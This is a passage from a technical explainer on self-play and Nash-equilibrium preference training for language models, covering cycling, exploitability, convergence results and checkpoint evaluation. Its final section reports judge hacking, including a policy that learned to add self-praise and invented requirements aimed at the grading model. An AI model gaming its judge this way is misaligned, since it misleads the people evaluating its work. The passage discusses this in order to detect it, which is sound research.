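- B: b × (0.1c − 0.4a)
- C: c × (0.2a − 0.1b)

Suppose the policy starts by giving responses A, B and C equally often. A wins 57% of its comparisons, C 53% and B 40%, so A's share grows fastest and B's shrinks. As B becomes rare, A wins less often, and C becomes the most common response because it beats A. B's share then grows because B beats C, and A's grows again because A beats B.

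| Point on the loop | A | B | C | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.07 |
| A at its peak | 38.5% | 20.5% | 41.0% | 0.06 |
| C at its peak | 6.5% | 12.9% | 80.6% | 0.05 |
| B at its peak | 9.0% | 55.0% | 36.0% | 0.15 |
| End of the loop | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.07 |

The policy returns exactly to its starting point because the product a × b² × c⁴ stays constant during training. This product is largest at the Nash policy, (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), so a policy that starts with a smaller product can't reach it, however long it trains. Stopping when B is at its peak gives a policy twice as exploitable as the one at the start.

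Real updates have a finite size, which widens the loop. A common update, multiplicative weights, multiplies each answer's probability by e^(η × win rate), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Each step changes the divergence KL(Nash policy, policy) by the logarithm of the average of e^(η × win rate), minus η/2. This change is never negative, because the average win rate is one half and the exponential curve bends upwards. With a learning rate of 1, the distance from the Nash policy grows by about 0.6% per step when the policy is close to it.

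### Why the average converges

The policy never settles, but its average over a loop is exactly the Nash policy. The logarithm of a has the same value at the start and end of a loop, so 0.4b − 0.2c must average zero, which means C's average share is twice B's. The equation for B likewise shows that C's average share is four times A's. The average shares of A, B and C are therefore 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

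A more general argument uses regret, the extra reward that the best single answer would have earned over the whole of training compared with the policies actually used. In self-play, the policy always earns an average reward of one half, because it plays against itself. The regret per step is therefore

max over answers y of the average of P(y beats policy at step t) − 1/2

which is the exploitability of the average policy. Any algorithm whose regret per step goes to zero thus produces an average policy that approaches the Nash policy. For multiplicative weights with N answers, T steps and a suitable learning rate, the exploitability of the average is at most √(log N / 2T). With three answers and 1,000 steps, that is 0.023.

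*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) used this result to simplify training. Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, which takes twice the memory and is often unstable. But if both players start with the same policy and use the same algorithm, the symmetry of the game keeps them identical at every step, so one copy is enough. The paper's method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), rewards each output with its win rate in a round robin. *REBEL* (2024) describes how to apply this to language models, where the reward function changes at each iteration because the opponent changes.

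The guarantee covers the average policy, but trainers usually deploy the latest one. Using the average would require storing every version of the model and picking one at random for each answer. Averaging the models' weights avoids storing every version, but it doesn't average their answer probabilities. Munos and colleagues tried it with two averaging speeds, using the averaged model as the opponent. The averaged model beat the latest one in 65.9% of comparisons in one setting and 48.0% in the other.

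### Making the latest policy converge

The penalty for leaving the reference policy already pulls the policy inwards as it circles. If the pull is strong enough for the step size, the policy spirals towards the regularized equilibrium. In the running example with a learning rate of 1, a policy close to the equilibrium spirals inwards when τ = 0.01 but outwards when τ = 0.001.

Munos and colleagues also change the opponent. In their algorithm, Nash-MD, the policy plays against a mixture of itself and the reference policy:

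opponent(y) proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) × ref(y)^(ητ)

new π(y) proportional to opponent(y) × e^(η × P(y beats opponent))

With a learning rate that falls over time, the latest policy after T steps satisfies

KL(regularized equilibrium, latest policy) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, which is an advantage for language models, but it is loose. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps with τ = 0.1. Lowering τ to 0.01 moves the target closer to the Nash policy but raises the number of steps to 8 million.

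Another remedy, from *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025), is to take a trial step against the current policy, then return to the starting point and take the real step against the trial policy. The real step turns inwards because the trial policy is slightly further around the cycle. When the policy is near the Nash policy in the running example, with a learning rate of 1 and no penalty, each such step reduces its distance from the Nash policy by about 0.6%, whereas a plain step increases it by about the same amount.

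EGPO's latest policy approaches the regularized equilibrium at a linear rate, so the bound on the remaining divergence shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If the trainer knows the exact win rates, the policy can also reach any desired exploitability in the original game with a small enough penalty τ. For three answers and an exploitability of 0.025, the theorem sets τ to about 0.011. Noisy verdicts add 4σ² × log(3N)/τ to the bound on the divergence, where σ² measures the noise and N is the number of possible answers. Keeping this term below 0.1 at τ = 0.011 would take roughly 1,900 verdicts per answer at every step. The theorem also limits the learning rate to about 1/(2N), which is far too small to train a language model.

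*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the latest policy can converge to the original equilibrium without any penalty. The proof is for optimistic multiplicative weights, which extrapolates from the last two sets of win rates. After an initial phase, convergence is linear if some Nash policy gives every answer a positive probability. The running example meets this condition, but adding a fourth answer that loses to the other three would break it. The condition is unrealistic for language models, which can write any number of bad answers.

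All these proofs treat each answer's probability as a separate number that the trainer can adjust. In a neural network, changing one answer's probability changes many others. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study self-play with shared parameters, under assumptions about how smoothly the parameters affect the policy. Their proof that plain self-play converges requires a strong enough penalty. It remains open whether weaker penalties cause instability in this setting or the proof requires a stronger penalty than necessary.

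The remedy adds a second penalty for moving away from a slowly changing copy of the policy. While the copy is fixed, the two penalties are strong enough to keep self-play stable. The trainer then updates the copy to match the new policy and repeats the process. Because the copy keeps moving, the final target depends only on the original, weaker penalty. In Nash Prox, the practical version, the copy is a moving average of the policy's weights.

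The theory requires batches to grow during training, because the best opponent changes whenever the policy does, and noise in an update affects both the policy and that opponent. If training covers many prompts, the number of comparisons in the general bound grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the remaining error. Halving the error could therefore take 16 times as many comparisons.

The guarantees differ in which policy they cover and which game it solves:

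| Method | Opponent | Policy that converges | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Current policy | Average | Original |
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current and reference policies | Latest | Regularized |
| EGPO | Policy after a trial step | Latest | Regularized; also original with exact win rates |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Current policy, with extrapolation | Latest | Original, if every answer has a positive Nash probability |
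| Self-play with a slow copy | Current policy | Latest | Regularized |

A policy learns only from sampled answers, and it may almost never sample a strong answer to which its reference model gives low probability. A better opponent doesn't solve this problem. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the regret of standard iterative methods can grow exponentially with 1/τ for this reason. The paper's method adds deliberate exploration and removes the exponential dependence.

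### What GRPO keeps of the guarantee

Round-robin rewards estimate the win rate against the current policy, so Dr. GRPO follows the self-play gradient on average, even with groups of two rollouts. Tiapkin and colleagues show that with groups of this size the gradient is equivalent to Online IPO, a method that uses squared error to fit a pair's log-probabilities to the judge's verdict. GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy acts as the τ term in the regularized game.

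But the guarantee depends on the update rule as well as the expected reward. Unlike multiplicative weights, an ordinary gradient step changes an answer's log-probability less when the answer is rare. Small gradient steps near the Nash policy also make the policy circle around it. SPPO, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, follows the theory more closely. It estimates each rollout's win rate among K samples and fits the change in the rollout's log-probability to η × (win rate − 1/2). Even then, the guarantee covers only the policy averaged over training.

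If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, more accurate verdicts can move training away from the Nash policy. Suppose that groups contain two answers and the trainer averages so many verdicts that the rewards are almost exact. A and B get 0.9 and 0.1, B and C get 0.6 and 0.4, and the division turns both pairs into advantages of +1 and −1. The margins disappear, and self-play circles around an equal mixture of the three answers instead of the Nash policy. With a single verdict per pair, the advantages are also +1 and −1, but the weaker answer sometimes gets the +1, so the average advantages preserve the margins.

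Larger groups have the same problem to a lesser extent. At the Nash policy, the average advantages of A, B and C should all be zero, but with groups of three and exact win probabilities, dividing by the standard deviation makes them −0.10, +0.38 and −0.16. The distortion fades in very large groups, where the standard deviation hardly varies between groups, and Dr. GRPO avoids it altogether.

Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, since no probability has changed yet. If the trainer reuses the rollouts for several updates, clipping stops changes for some tokens but not others. This limits the step size, as the slow copy in Nash Prox does, but the combined update no longer matches the one in the proofs. Small groups add noise without biasing the undivided reward, and the trainer can compensate with more prompts per batch.

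### Letting one policy answer the other

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) removes the need for a mixture by changing the game. One policy, the Leader, commits to an answer. A second policy, the Follower, sees this answer and tries to beat it. The Leader gains nothing from randomizing, because the Follower responds to the actual answer.

In the running example without penalties, the Follower replies to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. The Leader therefore wins 30% of the time with A, 10% with B and 40% with C, so it chooses C, the single answer with the lowest exploitability. If the trainer applies the Follower repeatedly, the answers go from C to B to A and back to C, even though the judge prefers each new answer to the one before.

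Going around a preference cycle can be useful if the cycle comes from people with different tastes. Pásztor and colleagues consider three equally large groups, each with its own favorite answer. A user who draws two answers from the Nash policy sees their favorite 56% of the time, and one who draws three sees it 70% of the time. If the user instead sees a Leader's answer followed by the Follower's revisions, the figures are 67% for two answers and 100% for three. This benefit disappears when the cycle comes from a single judge who weighs features inconsistently.

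In practice, one language model plays both roles. As the Follower, it sees the first answer and an instruction to improve it. The training algorithm gives the Follower a higher learning rate so that it can keep up with the Leader, and its convergence guarantee covers only the average policies. Pásztor and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way on prompts from HelpSteer2, a set of dialogues with human ratings, and compared it with Nash-MD and with RLOO, a method that maximizes a scalar reward:

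| Answer | Against the original model | Against RLOO | Against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The Leader did about as well as Nash-MD. The Follower did better, but it had another answer to build on and required a second generation. Training for revision mattered, since the Nash-MD model's revisions of its own answers won 49.3% of the time, while the Follower's revisions of the Leader's answers won 60.5%.

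They also trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The Follower's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 44.6%, compared with 35.0% for the Leader and 8.8% for the starting model. But the Follower satisfied only 61.9% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, while the Leader satisfied 71.7%. So revising an answer can make a judge more likely to prefer it even when the revision follows the request less closely.

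### Long tasks

A robot or a software agent may act for thousands of steps, and comparing whole runs shows little about which steps were good. Colaço Carr and colleagues propose a Markov decision contest, in which the judge instead compares single moments, each made up of a state, such as a robot's position, and the action taken there. A policy is optimal if, for every other policy, a random moment from its long run does at least as well on average as a random moment from the other's.

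If every policy settles into a single long-run pattern of states, the agent provably doesn't need to remember its history to be optimal. It can choose its action, possibly at random, based on the current state alone. A linear program can also find the optimal policy exactly. For a task with 10 states and 4 actions, it needs only 51 variables, even though the task has more than a million policies that always take the same action in the same state.

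For larger tasks, their algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration, applies the self-play reward step by step, rewarding each moment according to how much the judge prefers it to a random moment from the current policy's run. The optimality gap of its average policy falls in proportion to 1/√K after K iterations, while the latest policy may keep cycling. Here the average is easier to obtain, because the agent can learn a single policy that visits each state and action as often as the average does. The deep-learning version can do this approximately from stored samples, although it returns the latest policy by default.

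Colaço Carr and colleagues tested the algorithm on 13 simulated robot tasks, 11 with ordinary rewards and two with cyclic preferences, using ten training runs per task. In one of the cyclic tasks, the optimal policy divides its time equally among three goals, so a single run can contain the whole mixture. The researchers conclude that their method learns more efficiently than SPO. On 12 of the 13 tasks, the confidence interval for its learning efficiency lay above SPO's or overlapped it. This criterion is weak because overlapping intervals don't show an advantage.

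The approach suits language models only if a judge can compare individual steps. A research report's quality often depends on how its parts fit together, so the state would have to include everything the model has written so far.

### Results with language models

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize online posts and had PaLM 2, a larger model, compare them. Their practical version of Nash-MD lets the trainer choose the opponent anywhere between the current policy and the fixed reference policy:

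| Opponent in training | Win rate against the reference | Win rate against the self-play model |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 98.3% | – |
| Mixture with 12.5% weight on the reference | 98.2% | 59.2% |
| Reference policy only | 94.3% | 21.1% |

The third model is an example of the weakness of a fixed anchor. It beat the anchor easily but lost badly to models that had trained against stronger opponents. It also did worse against the anchor than they did, so its training may simply have been less effective.

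The mixture model beat each of the 13 other models in the study, so it was the Condorcet winner among them and was not part of any preference cycle. It beat a model trained on a scalar reward 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues don't claim that their approach is better than reward training, because the two methods learned from different judges and the settings were not tuned.

Zhou and colleagues compared several algorithms on a small Gemma model, with another Gemma model as the judge in both training and the final comparison. EGPO beat the reference policy in about 77% of comparisons, Nash-MD in 73%, and self-play with a penalty in 72%. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat Nash-MD 53 to 56% of the time. The theory assumes that pairs are sampled uniformly from all possible answers, but most of these would be gibberish, so they sampled from the policy at a high temperature instead.

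They also report that the judge's preferences are non-transitive. Another algorithm, MPO, did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but won 51 to 54% of its direct comparisons with Nash-MD. This violates strong stochastic transitivity but isn't a cycle, because MPO beat Nash-MD and both beat the reference. The differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

Tiapkin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and compared the results using a larger Gemma model that had not supplied the training signal. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons with online IPO and 53.4% with online DPO. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and assumes a Bradley-Terry model. The online version samples new pairs from the current policy.

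Online DPO also beat Online IPO, by 52.8% to 47.2%, even though only Online IPO is designed to reach an equilibrium. So aiming at the equilibrium wasn't enough to improve the results, but using the slow copy apparently was. The margins of error, about 1.7 points, account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of this experiment because the available implementations were too slow, at roughly 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

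### Handling cycles or training online?

Methods that aim at an equilibrium usually sample new answers from the current policy and have a judge compare them. This can improve a model even if the judge's preferences are transitive. The training signal must at least contain cycles before the gains can be credited to how a method handles them.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, whose theoretical version converges to the Nash policy on average. The practical version samples five answers from the policy and adds one from a stronger teacher model. GPT-4o scores all six from 0 to 6, and the policy is trained with DPO on pairs whose scores are far enough apart. Because each answer gets one score, the pairs for a prompt can't form a cycle. They describe the procedure as an iterative form of DPO that doesn't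 inherit the theoretical guarantees.

It still raised a Llama model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% over three rounds, while DPO on a fixed dataset reached 37.0%. In separate runs, leaving out the teacher's answers, leaving out pairs from earlier rounds, and accepting only pairs that the teacher won each lowered the result by 6 to 10 points. The gain must therefore come from fresh samples, the teacher and the selection of pairs. GPT-4o was also the judge in the final test, which may have inflated all these figures.

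The evidence from image generation is similar. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, trained two diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Their method, Diff.-NPO, penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy and from its own previous version. For each prompt, the policy generates eight images, and five scoring models rank them. The images with the best and worst average ranks become the preferred and rejected images in a training pair.

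| Model and test prompts | Online DPO | Diff.-NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PartiPrompts | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| SDXL, PartiPrompts | 72.0% | 77.0% |

These are win rates against the original model, averaged over the same five scoring models. An average rank is again one number per image, so the training pairs for a prompt couldn't contain a cycle. Diff.-NPO differs from online DPO in its second penalty. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.89 on ImageReward, one of the five scoring models, when the two penalties had equal weight, and 0.69 when only the penalty for leaving the reference policy applied. As with Nash Prox, staying close to a recent version of the policy seems to help for reasons unrelated to cycles.

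Swamy and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that self-play can handle a cycle. They built intransitive preferences into a simulated control task by combining groups with different preferences. SPO consistently found the mixture that no policy beats, whereas training with a reward model always ended with a single behavior. For language models, the closest evidence comes from Pásztor and colleagues, who found that Nash-MD had a 60.7% win rate against RLOO under a learned judge with some intransitive preferences. But the same judge also trained Nash-MD, and they don't report the win rate separately for prompts with cycles.

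A better test would train two policies online with the same judge, prompts and number of comparisons. One would receive its win rate against the current policy as a reward. The other would receive a single score that the trainer refits to the same verdicts at each step, because a fixed score would also lose the benefit of fresh comparisons. If the refitted score did as well as the win rate on prompts with confirmed cycles, the gain would come from online training.

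## Checking a trained policy for cycling and exploitability

When rollouts compete with one another, their average reward stays at one half however much the policy improves, because each win for one rollout is a loss for another. A steadily improving policy therefore produces the same flat reward curve as one that cycles. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a model on its win rate within each group and tracked its progress by comparing it with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. The resulting curve can rise or fall, but, as with any fixed anchor, the policy may win more often against GPT-4o while losing to its own earlier versions.

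### Playing checkpoints against each other

To check for cycling, the trainer saves several checkpoints, which are copies of the policy from different points in training. Each checkpoint responds to the same held-out prompts, and the judge compares the responses from every pair of checkpoints in both presentation orders. This check needs the same judge and settings used in training, because the aim is to detect cycling under that judge's preferences.

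Suppose first that the policy improves steadily. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, and four checkpoints have scores of 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Each entry is the row's win rate against the column:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkpoint 1** | 50% | 27% | 18% | 15% |
| **Checkpoint 2** | 73% | 50% | 38% | 32% |
| **Checkpoint 3** | 82% | 62% | 50% | 44% |
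| **Checkpoint 4** | 85% | 68% | 56% | 50% |

All the win rates above 50% are below the diagonal, and they increase towards the left because older checkpoints are weaker. Checkpoint 4 beats checkpoint 3 only 56% of the time, so progress is slowing.

Now suppose that a greedy anchor sends the policy around the running example. The first checkpoint always answers A, the second C, the third B and the fourth A again:

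| | Against 1 (A) | Against 2 (C) | Against 3 (B) | Against 4 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkpoint 1 (A)** | 50% | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| **Checkpoint 2 (C)** | 70% | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| **Checkpoint 3 (B)** | 10% | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| **Checkpoint 4 (A)** | 50% | 30% | 90% | 50% |

Checkpoints 2, 3 and 4 each beat the one before, in 70%, 60% and 90% of comparisons respectively. But checkpoint 3 loses to checkpoint 1 in 90% of comparisons, and checkpoint 4 is no better than checkpoint 1. A trainer who compared only consecutive checkpoints would wrongly conclude that the policy had improved a lot.

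A cycle is a closed loop of wins among checkpoints, such as 2 over 1, 3 over 2 and 1 over 3. A loss to an earlier checkpoint doesn't prove a cycle, because the policy may have got worse. For example, if checkpoint 4 beats 1 but loses to 2 and 3, the results are consistent with the ranking 3, 2, 4, 1 from best to worst. But if every checkpoint beats its predecessor and a later one still loses to an earlier one, there must be a cycle.

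Real loops can be much weaker than this. In the self-play loop of the previous section, the policy always mixes the three answers. The starting policy and the policies at the peaks of A, C and B form a closed loop, but the winner of each match gets only 52 to 54% of the verdicts. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which plays checkpoints of a simulated badminton player against each other, gives a margin of error of about 7 points for 200 rallies per pair. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 2,400 rallies per pair. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but at 200 rallies some of the exceptions could be due to chance.

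An average over prompts can also hide a cycle. Suppose the latest checkpoint beats the first 60% of the time on nine tenths of the prompts, but on the remaining tenth the policy has cycled to an answer that loses 90% of the time. The overall win rate is still 55%. The trainer should sample several answers per checkpoint and look for cycles on individual prompts as well.

### Reports of cycling in language models

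Few published studies have looked for this kind of cycling in language models trained on a judge. *COMAL* (2024) comes closest. In a game with three answers and cyclic preferences, repeated rounds of DPO shifted nearly all the probability from one answer to another, and iterative IPO and SPPO also cycled. *COMAL* then trained a small Qwen model for up to 42 iterations, far more than usual, and compared its checkpoints head-to-head with the best checkpoints from seven training methods.

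Iterative IPO improved fastest at first but fell behind after one pass through the data, and its answers quickly grew longer. INPO, which penalizes moving away from a fixed reference model, began to decline after five passes. *COMAL* suggests convergence or overfitting as the reason. The best checkpoints of the iterative methods could be ranked without a cycle. Cycling within a run is still possible, because the experiment compared each checkpoint with the pool and not with its own predecessors. The same judge supplied both the training signal and the test verdicts.

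The separate judge that Tiapkin and colleagues used for their four language-model policies produced no loop either. In their artificial game with known preferences, exploitability rose and fell during training for every method except Nash Prox. Cycling would look like this, but the result comes from a small game rather than a language model.

Some reported cycles do not come from an intransitive judge. In *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), one model writes problems and another learns to solve them. The paper describes "cross-iteration mode cycling", in which the first model returns to kinds of problem it has used before. The usual repetition penalty covers only the current batch, so it kept falling while repetition across iterations rose. A memory of earlier problems reduced the damage. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) found loops of wins among language models playing board games,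 where the rules decide the winner.

### Searching for an opponent that wins

A clean triangle shows only that the policy beats its earlier versions. The trainer has to search for other opponents to learn whether any of them can beat it. Exploitability is the best possible opponent's win rate minus one half, so the same calculation for any opponent gives a lower bound. An opponent that wins 60% of the time proves that exploitability is at least 0.10.

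Best-of-n sampling is the search that takes the least compute. The trainer samples n answers to a prompt from the policy and uses the one that does best against the policy's other answers as the opponent. If the judge ranks all answers consistently and without ties, the best of n beats a new answer from the policy with probability n/(n+1), which is 80% for n = 4. This means the policy could improve by giving its better answers more often, and isn't a sign of a cycle. In the running example, best-of-n gains nothing against the Nash policy, since every answer wins half the time against it.

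The trainer must measure the chosen answer's win rate on fresh comparisons. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true win rate of 50%, and the judge compares each with 25 of the policy's answers. The luckiest candidate will win about 69% of its comparisons, which suggests an exploitability of 0.19 when there is none. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) avoids this error in a study of matching pennies. In this game, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, so a predictable player loses. The study fits an opponent to half of a model's replies and tests that opponent on the other half. Against six current models, the opponent earned 16 to 56% more than it would in equilibrium. When the models could use a randomizer, the gain was between −1.5% and 13.7%.

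Policies from other training runs are also useful opponents, and comparisons between methods often give a lower bound on exploitability without further evaluation. In the experiment by Pásztor and colleagues, the Follower's answers beat the Nash-MD model's 59.4% of the time. Under their preference model, the Nash-MD policy's exploitability is therefore at least about 0.09, even though it was trained to approach an equilibrium.

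The Follower's 60.5% win rate against its own Leader gives no such bound, because the Follower read the Leader's answer before writing its own. In the running example, a player with that advantage beats even the Nash policy 70% of the time, although the Nash policy has zero exploitability.

The most thorough way to look for exploits is to train an opponent against the policy. The trainer freezes the policy and trains a copy, using the copy's win rate against the frozen policy as the reward. The copy starts at 50%, so any reliable rise is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) used this approach, combining reinforcement learning with search. Its estimates approached the true exploitability in small games, and in a large game its method learned to exploit an AlphaZero agent.

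Training a new opponent against each of several checkpoints shows whether the policy is becoming harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this with successive versions of an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The opponent's average reward per round fell from about 1.0 against an early version to about 0.25 against later ones. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a newly trained opponent eventually beat the top-rated policy from every two-player method, so a high rating among existing players is weak evidence that a policy is hard to beat.

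Failing to find an opponent that beats the policy is only weak evidence that none exists, because each search covers only some of the possible answers. If a policy always answers A, best-of-n can only return A, even though C would beat A 70% of the time. If the policy answers C 1% of the time, 16 samples have only a 15% chance of including C.

A trained opponent may need more training before it finds an exploit. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a small Qwen model did poorly against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B in a social game until about the fiftieth training step, then began to exploit it. Stopping earlier would have made the larger model look safe. Playing too few games can also mislead. With the randomizer, the fitted opponent gained nothing against Claude Haiku 5.5 in matching pennies, but the confidence bounds allowed a gain of up to 14.3% for an opponent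 that knew the model's exact probabilities.

### Ranking against many opponents

The trainer usually has to choose one checkpoint or method, and comparing them against a single baseline can give a misleading order. In *COMAL*, for example, the best checkpoint of the COMAL method beats the best checkpoint of one INPO variant 55.2% of the time. But against the starting model, the INPO checkpoint wins 77.0% of the time and the COMAL checkpoint 74.5%, so a leaderboard with that baseline would rank the INPO checkpoint higher. The 2.5-point difference between these win rates could be due to chance.

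Xu and colleagues studied this on a larger scale by ranking 20 models on the AlpacaEval instructions, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Some of these changes are probably noise, since models that are nearly equal in strength swap places easily.

When the judge saw each pair in both orders and gave two verdicts per order, the majority preferences among the 20 models contained no loop and so fitted a single ranking, but the rankings still changed with the baseline. When the judge gave only one verdict per pair, in a random order, a loop of three models appeared. The study of 22 benchmark anchors found a similar dependence on the baseline.

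Their remedy is a round robin with Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the results. They compared it with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models:

| Ranking method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | 81.4% | 35 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 30 |
| Single baseline, corrected for length | 95.0% | 17 |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 13 |

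The last column follows from the Kendall correlations in the paper. Round-robin rankings match human rankings better in both cases, but correcting for the judge's preference for long answers improves the match much more. A trainer with limited time should make that correction first.

A full round robin takes more computation as the pool grows, because a new model has to play every model in it. Xu and colleagues therefore propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM). A new model first plays a random opponent, and the trainer updates the Bradley-Terry scores. The new model then repeatedly plays the closest-scoring opponent it hasn't yet played. With M models already in the pool, it plays about log₂ M matches, or five instead of 20 when M is 20. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the round-robin rankings did.

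SWIM works well for ranking many checkpoints but poorly for finding cycles. It favors opponents of similar strength, so it may skip an old, low-rated checkpoint that beats the new one. Even if it compared the two, the fitted scores couldn't represent that loss.

Nash averaging, from Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, is an alternative to the average win rate. It works as follows:

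1. The trainer converts each win rate in the table into log-odds.
2. The trainer finds the mixture of models that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several, the most even one counts.
3. Each model's score is its average log-odds against that mixture.

This is the Nash policy again, with whole models in place of answers and log-odds in place of probabilities. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) calls it a rediscovery of maximal lotteries. In the steady-progress example, the mixture is checkpoint 4 alone, and the scores are −1.75, −0.75, −0.25 and 0. In the cycling example, all four checkpoints score 0, so none counts as the best.

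The average win rate instead ranks checkpoint 2 first in the cycling example, but only because the trainer saved answer A twice. Neighboring checkpoints are often near-copies, so a plain average depends on how often the trainer saved the policy in each phase. Nash averaging, like the Nash policy, is unaffected by exact copies.

Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the result depends on the quality of the pool. If no checkpoint answers C, A looks unbeatable. Scores can also jump, and in one of their examples a tiny change in the results turns a three-way tie into a score of about −1.5 for one model.

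In a second version of the method, an adversary chooses the tasks on which models are scored. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a case where this adversary used only two tasks and the strong Condorcet winner came last. That can't happen when models play each other directly, because a Condorcet winner then makes up the whole mixture. Direct play is therefore safer for checkpoints, and the trainer should keep the full table next to the scores.

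### Telling a cyclic judge from an exploited one

All these checks inherit the judge's mistakes. A policy can rise steadily in the table, and an opponent can win easily, by finding answers that the judge overrates. To separate this from a cycle, the trainer repeats the checkpoint comparisons with an independent measure:

| | Training judge | Independent judges and people |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | Later checkpoints win | Later checkpoints win |
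| Exploited judge | Later checkpoints win | No progress, or a decline |
| Cyclic judge | A closed loop of wins | The loop may or may not reappear |

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives a clear example of the second row. Small Qwen models solved school mathematics problems, and a judge that couldn't see the correct answers decided whether each solution was right. It judged one solution at a time, so cycles were impossible. With one judge, the smaller model's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while its true accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. None of the 12 combinations of model and judge raised accuracy by more than 4 points. Rewarding truly correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no detectable gain, so the judge alone doesn't explain the smaller model's lack of progress.

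Length is a useful warning sign but can miss this problem. *Writing-Zero* reports signs of reward hacking in longer answers with more self-justification. In one of Wang's combinations, however, the wrong solutions that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and the others 183. Those that fooled the judge were fluent but had an error somewhere in the working.

A second judge can also fail to reveal exploitation. Liu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, then used gpt-oss-120b to grade the policies. When the small judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, training scores rose while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell, which revealed the exploitation. But policies trained with small judges that reasoned first scored well under both judges.

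One of these policies was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on win rates from a pairwise judge. On Arena-Hard v2, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3. GPT-4.1 graded the test, with a correction for style. The model scored this high because it had learned to add text aimed at the judge, such as praise for itself and invented requirements that its own answer met. Reading the outputs revealed this after three judges and the style correction had missed it.

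People should therefore read a sample of answers from the latest checkpoint and compare some of them blind with answers from an earlier checkpoint. About 270 comparisons give a margin of error of 6 percentage points, enough to detect a large false gain. The Beam developers' fortnightly human ratings served the same purpose.

*S-SPPO* (2026) describes a third cause of trouble in self-play, which is a judge that confidently prefers one of two answers with the same meaning. Training then amplifies meaningless differences, and the policy degenerates. The trainer can test for this by having the judge compare paraphrases, for which its preference probabilities should be close to one half.

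If the training judge produces a closed loop, a second judge and some people should compare the same answers. If only the training judge shows the loop, it is a quirk of that judge, and a different judge or clearer criteria may remove it. A loop that people reproduce probably comes from differences in taste or from a real conflict between qualities. Cycling and exploitation can also occur together, since an answer that exploits the judge may be one step of the loop. There are few reports of cycling in trained language models and clear reports of exploitation, so a trainer whose policy gets worse should suspect exploitation first.
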